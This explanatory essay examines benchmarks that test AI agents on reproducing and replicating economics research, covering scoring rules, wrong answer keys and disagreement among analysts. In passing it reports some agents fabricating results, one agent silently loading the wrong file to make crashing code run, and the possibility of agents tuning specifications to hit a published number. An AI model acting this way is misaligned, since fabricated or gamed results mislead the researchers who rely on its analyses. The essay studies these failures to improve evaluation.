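The agents did much better at running the analysis and interpreting its results than at finding data. GPT-5 found all of the human team's sources in only 3 of 19 cases, and most of the links it returned were wrong. The scoring was fairly generous, since a link to the US Census Bureau's download site counted as a match for a specific folder of county population data. But an agent that found a different, equally suitable dataset would get no credit.

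A failed search has no effect on the later stages, because every agent then receives the prepared data. In the main test, agents also receive code from the original authors or the human replicators, so much of the remaining work is closer to rerunning a study than to designing a new one. When the builders withheld the code from GPT-5, its written plan improved, apparently because it spent more time exploring the data, but its interpretation and verdicts got worse.

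GPT-5 gave 30 correct verdicts out of 39, or 77 percent, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 62 to 87 percent. It judged four more claims correctly than o3 did. GPT-5-mini did slightly worse than it would have by confirming every claim.

### How a successful run produced the wrong verdict

In the main test, agents had to translate any code in other languages into Python. This avoided many installation problems and usually made execution more successful, but translation can introduce mistakes.

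In one case, the original R script loaded a file called *data_clean_5pct.rds*. The agent's Python version didn't load any data and crashed. After reading the error message, the agent added a line that loaded *data_clean.rds*, a different file in the same folder. The script then ran without errors, and the agent drew the wrong conclusion from the wrong data.

The marks for the written stages also depend heavily on the marker. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the marker, o3's score for interpretation fell from 95 to 72, while GPT-5's fell only from 91 to 77, putting GPT-5 ahead. GPT-4o's marks correlated better with human marks (0.66, against 0.53 for GPT-5's), but the human markers agreed only moderately with one another. The verdicts are more reliable evidence because they don't depend on a marker's opinion.

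All four models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes in the code and may also search better, but these results can't show by how much.

### Why a high score at one level does not carry over

The headline scores seem to fall only gently as the agent has more to decide, but they measure success in different ways:

| Level | Headline score | What counts as success | What it mainly measures |
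|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 97% of tasks | the right values | turning instructions into code |
| Methods description | over 80% of the coefficients produced | within 1.96 standard errors of the published number | preparing data and filling gaps in a description |
| Question only | 83% of estimates | inside the reference's confidence interval | choosing a design, though only indirectly |
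| New data | 77% of claims | the same yes-or-no verdict as the human team | running a replication and judging its result |

The standard for success gets looser further down the table. Guessing would almost never produce the right coefficient, but it would produce the right verdict on a replication about half the time. The gap between 77 and 97 percent therefore greatly understates the difference in performance.

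Error feedback, the main advantage that agents have over chatbots, also helps less at the later levels, because overlooking an instrument or loading the wrong file doesn't crash the code. In *ReplicatorBench*, GPT-5 and o3 scored almost the same on execution but differed by ten points on their verdicts. That gap amounts to four claims and could be due to chance.

An agent can score well at a later level without having the earlier skills. GPT-5.3 often got a good estimate from a design that Sawarni and colleagues marked as wrong, and an agent can reach the right verdict on a replication by using someone else's code.

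To measure how much each kind of decision lowers an agent's grade, researchers would have to keep the studies, the agent and the scoring rule the same and withhold the specification one piece at a time. Kohler and colleagues took a first step with ten papers, replacing the column-by-column specifications with a prose description about as detailed as a well-written methods section. The average grade fell by about a third of a letter, which was within the normal variation between runs. For these papers, a good methods section seems to have been almost as useful as exact instructions. The next step would be to remove the prose description too and give the agent only the paper's research question.

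## Is the reference answer itself right?

When an agent's number differs from the reference answer, a scoring program counts the difference as the agent's mistake. Sometimes the mistake is in the reference. The tutoring regression with school fixed effects gives a coefficient of 6, but there are at least four ways for a different number to get into the answer key:

| Fault | Example | Reference answer |
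|---|---|---|
| The package doesn't produce the printed number | the authors made their table from an older data file, in which pupil 1 scored 81 instead of 77 | 8 |
| The paper doesn't describe what the code does | the code leaves out pupil 1 because of absences, and the paper doesn't mention it | 5 |
| The code contains a mistake | one line wrongly marks pupil 8 as tutored | 7 |
| The benchmark builder makes a mistake | the builder copies the estimate without fixed effects from the next column | −0.5 |

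An agent that follows the instructions and reports 6 fails in all four cases, even with a tolerance of 10 percent.

### Printed numbers that the package doesn't produce

Two large studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other about how common this is, but they counted different things. *Scaling Reproducibility* (Xu and Yang) found that 237 of 251 political science papers with accessible packages (94.4 percent) were fully reproducible. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro) flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of 4,452 economics articles or their appendices (78 percent). Both studies used a language model to help run the papers' original code.

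| | Xu and Yang | Schwartz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Journals | three in political science | five in economics |
| Years | 2010 to 2025 | 2000 to 2026 |
| Packages | 251 that could run, from a random sample of 384 papers | 4,452, all that were available |
| Numbers compared | coefficients in the main text's regression tables | findings in the article and its online appendix |
| Result | every coefficient matched in 94% of papers | at least one flagged discrepancy in 78% of articles |

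Xu and Yang's workflow collects every coefficient that a paper's replication code produces, rounds each to as many decimals as the paper prints, and looks for an exact match for each printed coefficient. A paper counts as "fully reproducible" only if every printed coefficient has a match.

The criterion is lenient in other ways. The 94.4 percent rate excludes 109 papers without a package and 24 with restricted data. The workflow also repaired ten packages, for example by installing missing Stata commands or correcting a column name, and nine of them then reproduced fully. Without those repairs, the rate would have been 91 percent.

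Of the 14 papers that fell short, only one had code that ran and produced coefficients clearly different from the printed ones. Seven lacked some of the data or code, or had an unreadable file. In the other six, the workflow couldn't finish the analysis or match each output to its table.

Xu and Yang argue that an exact match on the coefficient implies that the whole specification is right, including the controls, the fixed effects and the sample. That is mostly true, but they don't compare standard errors, so a package that clusters them differently from the published table would still pass. InferenceNet's answers also include standard errors and p-values, and the 94.4 percent is no evidence that those are right.

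The economics figure sounds alarming partly because an article contains so many numbers. If each of the 296 table cells in an average paper from Kohler and colleagues' set had a 0.5 percent chance of a discrepancy, independently of the others, then

*share of papers with at least one discrepancy = 1 − 0.995²⁹⁶ ≈ 77 percent*

So the 78 percent is compatible with more than 99 percent of the printed numbers being right. Discrepancies probably cluster in the worst packages, which would make the share of wrong numbers higher, but still far below 78 percent.

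The headline count also doesn't distinguish a slip in the last decimal from a wrong main result. It isn't final, because Schwartz and colleagues are still improving the workflow and have computed less of the appendices than of the articles.

The political science result gives someone building an answer key reason to trust main coefficients from packages that run, at least after some repairs. The economics result is a reason to check each number taken from anywhere in a paper or its appendix. Using the code's output as the reference avoids printed numbers that the package can't produce, provided the builder has the right data and software versions.

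Small differences in the data can also change an estimate greatly. Schwartz and colleagues tested 1,908 articles and found that removing a single unit from the data changed a reported estimate by more than 100 percent in 963 of them. An agent that rebuilds such a dataset almost perfectly could still produce an estimate far from the reference answer.

### Papers that don't describe their own code

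An agent that writes its own analysis depends on the paper's description, and that description may leave out something the code does. Kohler and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare the agents' code with the authors', and a language model then traced each difference to one of four sources:

- The package lacks some of the data.
- The paper describes the authors' code incompletely or incorrectly.
- The methods description that the researchers' own software extracted from the paper is faulty.
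- The agent didn't follow the methods description.

The model traced more than three quarters of the differences to a specific source. The most common source was the papers' descriptions, followed by the agents' errors. For the strongest agents, their own errors were a fairly small part of the total.

Three examples show how little it takes:

| What the paper leaves out | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | OpenCode with GPT-5.4 | Authors' code |
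|---|---|---|---|
| the number that stands for Democrats in the data | 100 (grade C) | 200 (grade B) | 200 |
| the codes that indicate support for Democrats | A1 and A2 (grade D) | A4 and A5 (grade B) | A4 and A5 |
| the type of F-statistic | a Python package's built-in version (grade D) | Kleibergen–Paap, reconstructed by hand (grade B) | Kleibergen–Paap |

In an instrumental variables analysis, the F-statistic measures how strongly the instrument predicts the treatment. It has several versions, including the Kleibergen–Paap version, which allows for clustered errors. An analyst can't tell from the data file which version the authors reported, but might be able to work out the party codes by checking the code for a politician whose party is well known.

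GPT-5.4 may have got these details right through careful checking, familiarity with economists' habits, or luck, and the score doesn't show which. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) similarly cautions that a model may agree with the original finding more closely than human analysts do because it sticks closer to the paper, not because it is more accurate.

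The tracing is uncertain. Human checkers confirmed 49 of 53 differences, but only 33 of 49 assigned causes. GPT-5.4, which assigned the causes, was also one of the models under test, and when Kohler and colleagues had a Claude model assign them instead, the share of errors attributed to agents changed. The finding that papers are often too vague looks solid, but the exact split of errors between authors and agents doesn't.

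A mismatch between text and code can even reverse a result. In *Can AI do replications?*, the economist Michael Wiebe uses ten problems from his earlier critique of a 2021 paper by Moretti, which asks whether inventors produce more patents in larger clusters of inventors. One table uses citations as a measure of a patent's quality. Moretti writes that the outcome is the logarithm of citations, but the code uses

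*log(citations + 0.00001)*

presumably because zero has no logarithm. Going from no citations to one then raises the outcome by 11.5, while going from one to ten raises it by only 2.3. The regression therefore mainly measures whether patents have any citations at all.

According to Wiebe, this choice flips the sign of the estimate. An agent that read the text and made a milder adjustment, such as adding 1, could fail even the loosest scoring rule, which requires only that the sign match the reference answer.

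A builder can avoid this by writing the instructions from the code instead of the paper. Kohler and colleagues don't, because they want to know whether papers contain enough information for someone else to repeat the analysis. Their scores therefore measure the clarity of the papers as well as the skill of the agents.

### Mistakes in published code

Rerunning a program doesn't reveal a mistake in it, since the same mistake produces the same number every time. Brodeur, Mikola and Cook (2024), in *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, report coding errors in about 25 percent of 110 economics and political science papers, not counting minor problems such as missing packages and broken file paths. Most of the papers' results were still fully reproducible.

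The papers came from leading journals that enforce data-sharing rules. In the 2026 version of the study, Brodeur and colleagues warn that such a selective sample may overstate reproducibility. If the 25 percent rate applied to the 286 articles behind InferenceNet's tasks, about 70 would contain a coding error somewhere. Many of those errors wouldn't affect the estimate in the answer key, so the share of wrong answers would be smaller, but nobody has measured it.

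Newer papers have errors too. In November 2026, *The Economist* described a review of 100 papers (quoted in Cowen 2026, *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*). Refine, a company that checks research, picked the papers at random from those the top five economics journals had accepted in the first nine months of the year. Several AI models reviewed each paper, and a person then checked it for serious errors. The review flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, and one paper in ten had at least one grave error.

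The one-in-ten figure is more useful, because the human check concentrated on serious errors. With 100 papers, the true rate could plausibly be from 6 to 17 percent. The figure covers more than coding errors, since *The Economist* notes that other problems concerned interpretation or inconsistencies between tables and text.

Moretti's paper shows how a coding error gets into an answer key. One analysis uses an instrument based on year-to-year changes within each city. Wiebe found that the code calculates these changes without first sorting the data by city. The invented numbers below show what can happen if the rows are in order of year instead:

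| City | Year | Patents | Correct change | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2000 | 10 | none | none |
| B | 2000 | 50 | none | +40 |
| A | 2001 | 12 | +2 | −38 |
| B | 2001 | 53 | +3 | +41 |

The last column mostly measures the difference in size between the two cities. Stata still prints a coefficient, a standard error and a p-value that look normal.

If a builder turns that coefficient into a test item and correctly describes the instrument as the year-to-year change within a city, an agent that sorts the data properly will get a different coefficient and fail. An agent that reruns the authors' code will pass, and one that forgets to sort may pass too.

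The code also mishandles gaps in the data. Inventors appear only in years when they patent, but the code treats an inventor's next row as the next year. For someone with patents in 2001, 2002 and 2005, it therefore uses 2005 as the year after 2002. Correcting this shrinks the sample, and the estimate is no longer statistically significant.

Wiebe gave the paper and code to GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Refine to test whether they would find the ten problems. All three caught the sorting error. Across the ten problems, Wiebe gave them average marks of 5.8, 5.9 and 2.3 out of 10. Refine did worst partly because users can't direct it to a specific result, and Wiebe notes that it isn't designed for evaluating code. Refine's review for *The Economist* may therefore have missed some coding errors, although it may have improved in the meantime.

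AI checkers have improved. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested how many errors they detect in policy evaluation papers. In February 2026, the best models missed one error in six. By July, Codex 5.6 Sol missed one in a hundred on the single-error part of the test. Benchmark builders could now use AI to screen every replication package before writing tasks, though someone would still have to separate real errors from false alarms.

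### Mistakes by the benchmark builder

Even if the paper and the code are right, a builder can copy the wrong number, write an ambiguous question or set too narrow a tolerance. Kohler and colleagues found some such errors in their own extraction step. All seven systems received the same extracted descriptions, so a mistake there could lower all their scores.

The best-documented case is CORE-Bench. In late 2025, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran Claude Opus 4.5 on it in Claude Code and noticed that the grading was rejecting correct answers. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the benchmark's builders checked and agreed. They found problems in nine tasks, accepted the agent's answers to eight and removed the ninth, which raised the agent's score from 78 to 95 percent.

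Some of the problems came from the prediction interval that CORE-Bench uses as its tolerance. When the builders' three runs of a package gave the same number, the interval shrank to a single point, so an agent could fail because of a tiny rounding difference between two computers.

Other questions had more than one valid interpretation, but the answer key accepted only one. The task the builders removed was impossible because its code downloads a dataset from a web address that no longer works.

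These problems had gone unnoticed for more than a year. When the benchmark came out, the best agents solved about 20 percent of the tasks, and at most nine of their roughly 36 failures could have come from faulty tasks. A builder who checked a few failures would mostly have found real agent errors. Opus 4.5 failed only ten tasks before the regrading and two after it, so eight of its ten failures came from errors in the benchmark.

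Wrong answer keys limit how high any agent can score. With nine faulty tasks out of 45, the limit was about 80 percent, and Opus 4.5 nearly reached it. Wrong keys also narrow the gaps between agents' scores. If a fifth of the keys are wrong and no agent matches them, an agent that would score 90 percent with correct keys scores 72, and one that would score 60 scores 48, so a 30-point lead shrinks to 24.

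### Finding the wrong answers

Builders have three practical checks, and each can catch faults that another misses:

| Check | Package doesn't produce the number | Paper and code differ | Mistake in the code | Builder's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the code and compare the output with the key | yes | no | no | if the builder copied the wrong number |
| Have two people solve the item without seeing the key | yes | yes, if the instructions follow the paper | yes, if the instructions don't repeat the mistake | usually |
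| Examine items that strong agents all miss | usually | often | often | often |

Rerunning the code takes little time now that agents can do most of it. Xu and Yang's workflow took a median of less than ten minutes for papers whose code it ran. Builders should repeat the run, because some code gives a different result each time, and then no single number from the package can serve as a precise reference. According to Wiebe, for example, Moretti's data cleaning merges files without identifying which rows belong together, so different runs produce different datasets.

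Having two people solve each item costs much more, but it is the most direct test of whether the instructions lead to the answer. The two solvers should work separately and use only what the agent will receive. If they agree with each other but not with the key, the key is probably wrong. If they disagree, the instructions may be unclear, or one solver may have made a mistake. In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Pörtner reports that 146 research teams agreed less after they had to follow a shared design, partly because some didn't follow it correctly. Disagreement is therefore a reason to review the item, not to remove it automatically.

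With 1,000 tasks, a builder might have people solve a random sample and use the agents' answers to choose which other tasks to check. The most suspicious tasks are those where several strong agents report the same number and the answer key has a different one, because independent mistakes rarely produce identical coefficients. But agents can share a mistake, for example if they all use the same Python package with the same default F-statistic, so a person still has to find out why they agree.

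Checking only failures will bias scores upward, because regrading a failed answer can raise an agent's score but never lower it. Developers also have much more reason to look for unfair failures than for undeserved passes. Xu and Yang's human review concentrated on failures too. Checking a random sample of passes as well would show how often agents get credit for matching a wrong number. Benchmark builders should apply every correction to all the agents on a leaderboard, since regrading only the best one would exaggerate its lead.

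## What if several analyses are defensible?

Suppose the tutoring study's code contains no mistakes, and the benchmark builder copies the right coefficient, 6, into the answer key. Another careful economist might leave out pupil 1 for missing too much school and get 5. Both analyses are defensible, but a scoring rule with a 5 percent tolerance would mark 5 as wrong. In the smoking exercise, Chen and colleagues' scoring rule also rejected a variant that they themselves allowed.

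### Many teams, one dataset

Researchers have measured how often this happens by giving many teams the same data and question. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias and nine didn't. The teams' odds ratios, where 1 means no difference, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Their analyses used 21 different combinations of control variables.

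The disagreement was deeper in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), in which 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. About a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, 17 percent were significantly positive, and the rest were not significant. The teams reached 89 conclusions, because some drew separate ones for two measures of immigration. The hypothesis was rejected in 54, supported in 23, and judged untestable with these data in 12. An agent that reaches the last conclusion, which may be the best one, can't get credit on a benchmark that requires a number.

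Breznau and colleagues also looked for the choices that caused the disagreement. They recorded 107 decisions that at least three teams had made, but the research design explained only 2.6 percent of the variation in the estimates. No two of the 1,261 models were identical. If this is typical, a benchmark builder can't make analysts agree just by specifying a few big choices in the instructions.

In *Nonstandard Errors*, Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) had 164 teams test six hypotheses about trading in a European stock index future. One was that market efficiency hadn't changed over time. The median estimate was a fall of 1.1 percent a year, with an interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the estimates) of 6.7 percentage points. The median team's standard error was 2.5 percentage points, which by itself would imply an interquartile range of about 3.4. On this question,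 the analysts' choices added more uncertainty than the sample did, but any one team's paper would have shown only the uncertainty from the sample.

This spread is larger than defensible choices alone would produce. Some of the immigration teams changed their results after the organizers found coding mistakes. In the finance study, estimates varied less among teams whose work was easier to reproduce and among teams whose papers other researchers rated higher.

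### When the organizers fix more of the choices

A study by Huntington-Klein, Pörtner and colleagues is the most useful for benchmark builders, because its 146 teams did the same task three times with less freedom each time. They estimated how Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) affected the probability of working full-time. DACA is a 2012 program that lets some immigrants who came to the United States illegally as children work legally. In the first round, teams could choose almost everything. In the second, the organizers told them whom to count as treated and whom to compare them with. In the third, the teams also received a cleaned dataset.

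| | Free choice | Shared design | Shared design, clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median effect, in percentage points | 3.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Middle half of the effects | 1.4 to 5.1 | 1.5 to 5.8 | 3.1 to 5.8 |
| Lowest and highest effect | −4.9 and 66 | −39 and 85 | −81 and 65 |
| Share of effects that were significant | 78% | 60% | 64% |
| Middle half of the sample sizes | 61,600 to 356,787 | 18,981 to 48,125 | 17,379 to 17,382 |

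The interquartile ranges in the table are 3.7, 4.3 and 2.7 points. The abstract's figures are 3.1, 4.0 and 2.4 because the researchers gave more weight to the more precise estimates there. In both sets of figures, the teams agreed less after they received a shared design and more after they received clean data, although the changes in overall variance could be due to chance.

The second round went badly because many teams didn't build the treated group the organizers had defined. In one of the study's tables, only 47 of 145 matched the definition exactly, and the text gives an even lower share, 20 to 25 percent. Some mismatches were tiny, such as including people who arrived at age 16 when the limit was under 16. Teams that matched the definition tended to find larger effects, like those most teams found in the third round. Much of the disagreement in the second round was therefore error,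 and a benchmark would be right to mark it as wrong.

The third round is stronger evidence against a single answer because everyone had the same people in the same file, with the treated group already marked. An answer key with the median of 5.0 points and a 5 percent tolerance would have accepted only answers between 4.75 and 5.25. At least half of these researchers, most of whom had doctorates, would have failed, since a quarter got 3.1 or less and a quarter got 5.8 or more.

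The teams could still choose the estimator, the controls and the type of standard error. Across all rounds, they submitted 435 analyses with 333 different sets of controls. About 27 percent of submissions clustered the standard errors by state, 13 percent by state and year, and 15 percent in some other way, while 22 percent made no adjustment. Individual teams did not consistently find large or small effects, and a team's estimate in one round barely predicted its estimate in the next.

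### A software convention that breaks the tolerance

Even two analysts who agree on all of these choices can report different standard errors, because their software applies different corrections. A common one multiplies the standard error by

*√((N − 1) / (N − K))*

where *N* is the number of observations and *K* is the number of coefficients the regression estimates. The correction makes up for the fact that a regression with many coefficients fits its own sample too well.

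The difficulty is what to count in *K*. Take a study of 500 firms over 5 years, with five explanatory variables and a fixed effect for each firm. *N* is 2,500. Some programs count only the five variables, and others also count the 500 fixed effects:

| | K | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Without the fixed effects | 5 | √(2,499 / 2,495) = 1.001 |
| With the fixed effects | 505 | √(2,499 / 1,995) = 1.119 |

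The second standard error is 11.8 percent larger than the first, although the data, the regression and the coefficient are the same. An agent that follows one convention fails a 5 percent tolerance if the reference follows the other. Two of Stata's commands for fixed effects, *areg* and *xtreg*, have traditionally followed different conventions when the standard errors are clustered by firm, so telling the agent to use Stata would not settle which convention to follow.

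The gap depends mainly on the number of years of data per firm. With *T* years, the ratio of the two standard errors is close to √(T / (T − 1)), whether there are 500 firms or 5,000.

| Years per firm | Gap between the two standard errors |
|---|---|
| 2 | 42% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 10 | 5.4% |
| 20 | 2.6% |

So a 5 percent tolerance can absorb the difference only in panels of about 11 years or more.

The convention can also decide whether a result counts as significant. If the coefficient is 2.1 and the smaller standard error is 1.00, the p-value is about 0.04. With the larger standard error, it is about 0.06. Few economists would consider these different findings, but a rule that checks significance would treat them as different. The simplest remedy is to name the correction in the instructions. If the builder doesn't know which correction the authors' software used, the answer key can include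 both standard errors.

### Agents disagree too

Agents don't converge on the best analysis, even though developers train them to give good answers. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave each agent one of three datasets, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. They made 4,946 runs, using four models and five versions of the prompt. An AI auditor rejected a third of the runs, for example because the agent had made up its results. The 3,303 accepted runs still gave different results. For the hypothesis that people who watch more TV news show a tighter link between their ideology and their policy views, the estimates ranged from negative to positive.

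The share of runs that supported the hypothesis depended heavily on the prompt. It differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between the two most extreme prompts, one describing the hypothesis as implausible and the other openly encouraging the agent to search for a supportive result. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a modest effect, so small differences in a benchmark's prompt wording probably don't matter much.

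Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, repeated the finance study's design with 150 Claude Code agents and data on an American stock fund. This cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, whereas the human version took about 27 years of combined work. On whether trading volume had grown, 95 percent of the variation in the agents' results came from the choice to measure volume in dollars or in shares. Both measures are normal, but agents that used dollars found a rise of about 6.1 percent a year, and those that used shares found a fall of about 4.6 percent.

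The agents also considered fewer options than people do. All 150 fitted a trend line, while 58 percent of the human teams had used a method based on relative changes. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that the instructions may have pushed the agents toward a trend line.

The choice of method varied with the model. To measure market efficiency, every agent that ran on Opus 4.6 used variance ratios, while 87 percent of those on Sonnet 4.6 used autocorrelations. Many agents revised their work after reading AI reviews of it, but the revisions brought them no closer together. Some groups converged after seeing the five top-rated reports, apparently by copying. When measuring volume, 87 percent of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68 percent of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Agreement among agents that have seen one another's work is therefore poor evidence that an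 answer is right.

The same agent can also produce different results each time it runs. Kohler and colleagues had two of their systems, Claude Code and Codex with GPT-5.4, reproduce 20 papers three times each, then compared each coefficient across runs of the same system. In 25 to 32 percent of comparisons, the two values differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error. If the first run had been used as the answer key, the second would often have failed, even with this fairly generous tolerance.

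Letter grades hide most of this variation, since more than 80 percent of the tables stayed within one grade across the three runs. Some of the variation probably comes from mistakes, and some from gaps in the papers' descriptions that an agent filled differently from run to run. One run per task is not enough to distinguish mistakes from gaps, or to rank two agents whose scores are close.

### Ten papers and 1,755 analyses

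Since agents produce alternative analyses so cheaply, researchers can use them to check how much a published result depends on its authors' choices. Gao and Xiao built a system for this and applied it to ten papers from a leading management journal. It divides the work among several agents so that none checks its own:

1. One agent reproduces the paper's main estimate. Nothing else starts until it succeeds.
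2. A second lists the decisions behind the estimate and the options for each, such as which years to include or how to define the outcome.
3. A third rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid, and chooses the method for calculating p-values before any estimates exist.
4. A fourth runs the selected combinations.
5. A fifth reviews the code and can send it back. It caught, for example, a placebo test that the true effect had contaminated.

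The agents proposed 1,857 options, of which they rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. The combinations they ran produced 1,755 estimates. Each paper cost $28 to $96 (median $56) and took two to five hours of agent time.

Five of the papers show how much the results varied. Gao and Xiao identify them only by letter to protect the authors' reputations.

| Paper | Estimates | Same sign as published | Same sign and significant | What happened |
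|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% | the effect was about half as large without controls measured after the treatment |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% | significance disappeared with coarser clustering |
| D, first outcome | 96 | 99% | 78% | the result held up |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% | the published sign depended on comparisons with units already treated |
| I | 168 | 64% | 10% | the effect shrank to between a quarter and a third once the agents allowed for an earlier trend |

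Under the valid alternative analyses, results usually kept their sign but often lost their significance. A scoring rule that checks only the sign would therefore accept nearly all the valid alternatives for papers A, C and D, while one that also checks significance would reject most of those for A and C.

In three of the ten papers, the agent that rated the options judged the paper's main choice invalid. If a test used these papers with open instructions, an agent that avoided that choice could fail, while one that repeated it would pass. Economists can reasonably disagree about matters such as clustering, so this isn't quite the same as a mistake in the reference.

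However, the percentages depend on which options the agents thought of and how they rated them, so they aren't a verdict on the papers. When Gao and Xiao repeated the exercise with a model from another company, the two models agreed on only 66 percent of the options they had in common and reached the same overall verdict for six of the ten papers. For paper I, the second model never proposed the control for the earlier trend, and the share of significant results rose from 10 to 46 percent. The ten papers also aren't a random sample, and outsiders can't check the assessments because the papers are anonymous.

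*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) covers many more papers, including 306 that claim an effect in a particular direction. But its agents went through each paper only once, and a single agent rated the choices, so nobody knows how different a second attempt would be.

### Fair questions and open questions

A benchmark builder has to decide how many choices to leave to the agent. If the task fixes every choice, it is fair to grade against a single answer. For example, if the tutoring task specifies the eight pupils, OLS, school fixed effects and ordinary standard errors, an agent that doesn't report 6 has made a mistake. But the task then tests only execution, because the builder has already decided how to handle schools and pupils. A task that asks only whether tutoring raises scores also tests judgment, but it is unfair to require 6 as the answer.

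Some evidence suggests that detailed instructions make analysts' estimates more similar. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented specification of one human team from the soccer study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around that team's original estimate. However, this test covered only one specification for one dataset, and other papers describe their methods in less detail.

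Marking against a single answer still has advantages. The builder stores only one number, and a short program can mark thousands of runs. Anyone who applies the rule gets the same score. A company whose agent did badly can't claim that the agent's unusual estimate deserved credit, as it might well do if a panel or a language model did the marking. A published specification has also usually been through peer review, unlike an agent's alternative.

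Unfair items have little effect on a ranking only if they lower every agent's score by a similar amount, which requires the agents to have similar habits. In the trading study, 34 of 35 agents that ran on OpenAI's Codex models measured volume in shares, but only 60 of the 150 Claude agents did. An answer key that used share volume would have favored the Codex agents, while one that used dollar volume would have reversed the ranking. Neither ranking would show which agents are better analysts. A single answer therefore suits tasks with full instructions much better than open ones.

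### Other ways to score an open task

A list of accepted answers, each with its own narrow tolerance, is better than a single range, which can include numbers that no sensible analysis produces. For trading volume, a range from −4.6 to 6.1 percent would include zero, which is wrong under either measure because agents that chose the same measure differed from one another by only a fraction of a percentage point.

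Whoever writes a list of acceptable answers may miss some good ones. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a paper on mapping the choices that agents make, reports that about a third of the 1,120 choices Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' work didn't fit the categories they had prepared. At least one of those choices changed a conclusion. A longer list would leave out fewer good answers but let more bad ones pass by luck.

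Builders can also score analytical choices separately from the numerical result, as Sawarni and colleagues do. BLADE, a 2024 benchmark by Gu and colleagues, compares an agent's variables, data transformations and statistical model with those in several experts' independent analyses, so more than one choice can be right. Scoring choices measures judgment directly, but the scores reflect the experts' blind spots, and an agent can describe a good analysis and then carry it out badly.

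The two kinds of score work best together. A builder could run all the defensible combinations in advance, as Gao and Xiao did, and store the results. The agent would submit its estimate and the specification behind it. One score would rate the specification, and the other would compare the estimate with the stored result for that specification. For example, an agent that counted shares would have to match the stored result for shares. At $56 per paper, producing these results for InferenceNet's 286 articles would cost about $16,000, and people would also need time to check them.

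Expert panels can judge answers that nobody foresaw, but they take a long time. In the finance study, 34 researchers each spent about two days rating about ten of the teams' papers. At that speed, giving two ratings to each of 1,000 answers from one agent would take 400 working days, although a benchmark answer is shorter than a paper. Having a panel rate the options once, when the builder writes the task, makes more sense than having it mark every run.

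Forecasting methods can be judged without a reference method, by comparing their forecasts with what later happened. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026) gave a coding agent the same instructions three times and asked it to find a better way of combining experts' forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. The three searches ended with different methods, all of which beat a simple average on the data up to 2016. On data from 2017 to 2025, which the agent didn't have in its workspace, two did better than the average and one did worse. But most empirical economics is about causes, and causal estimates can't be checked this way. For example, no later data will show what tutored pupils would have scored without tutoring.

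Simulated data can fill that gap. A builder could generate 200 datasets in which tutoring raises scores by exactly 5 points and have the agent analyze each one. Its estimates should average about 5, and about 95 percent of its 95 percent confidence intervals should contain 5. Any method that achieves this is acceptable, whether or not the builder thought of it. CauSciBench already includes simulated data, but models found the right method far more often on those data than on published studies, because simulated data are tidier. The builder also chooses how the data are generated, and therefore which problems the agent has to notice.

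A compromise is to keep real data and change only the treatment. Paper H studied a randomly assigned treatment. Gao and Xiao redrew the assignment at random many times, so that the true effect was zero, and applied the paper's specification each time. The estimates should have averaged zero, but they averaged about four-fifths of the published effect. A more complete set of fixed effects brought the average to zero. Such a test can show that a published specification is faulty even when people disagree about the right one, but it requires knowing how the treatment was assigned.

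## Could the agent recall, copy or aim for the published answer?

Defensible analyses of the same data can give different numbers, so an exact match with the published number is impressive unless the agent already knew it. Suppose a journal had published the tutoring study with its coefficient of 6. An agent might remember the 6 from its training data, or find it in the online article or in a file that the benchmark builder forgot to delete. It might also see the 6 and then change the controls and the sample until its regression produced 6 too. All of these involve leakage, which means that the reference answer reaches the agent by some route other than its own analysis.

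### Can agents name the papers?

To test whether their two agents remembered the 54 papers in SocSci-Repro-Bench, Alizadeh and colleagues gave them the anonymized data and code for each paper and asked them to guess its title, authors, journal and year. Claude Code got the title right for 18.5 percent of the papers, the authors for 20.4 percent and the year for 48.1 percent. It got all four details right for six papers (11.1 percent). Codex mostly answered "unknown" and fully identified none.

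Codex still got 62 percent of the tasks right, so an agent can do much of this work without recognizing the paper. For Claude Code, the six papers account for about 25 of the 221 tasks, at about four tasks per paper. Even if it answered all of those from memory and would otherwise have failed them, its score without memory would be about 82 percent instead of 93.

That limit holds only if the agent can name every paper whose results it can recall, which is doubtful. People often remember a finding but not the article's title, and the same may be true of models. The instructions also allowed agents to write "NA", so Codex's blanks may partly reflect caution.

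A model can also recall how researchers analyzed a dataset without identifying the paper. Researchers often post their code publicly, so the script may have been in the model's training data, and a distinctive column name could be enough to prompt the usual analysis. For example, in David Card's data on education and earnings, a model trained on econometrics textbooks may recall that *nearc4* is used as an instrument for education.

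An agent that reruns code gains little from remembering a paper's methods, because the code already contains them. Remembering the methods could help much more in the test by Kohler and colleagues, where agents had to fill gaps in the papers' descriptions. Those agents were given the research question, the country and the data sources, which would often be enough to identify the paper. All 48 papers are from 2020 to 2023, long before the training data of the GPT and Claude models ended.

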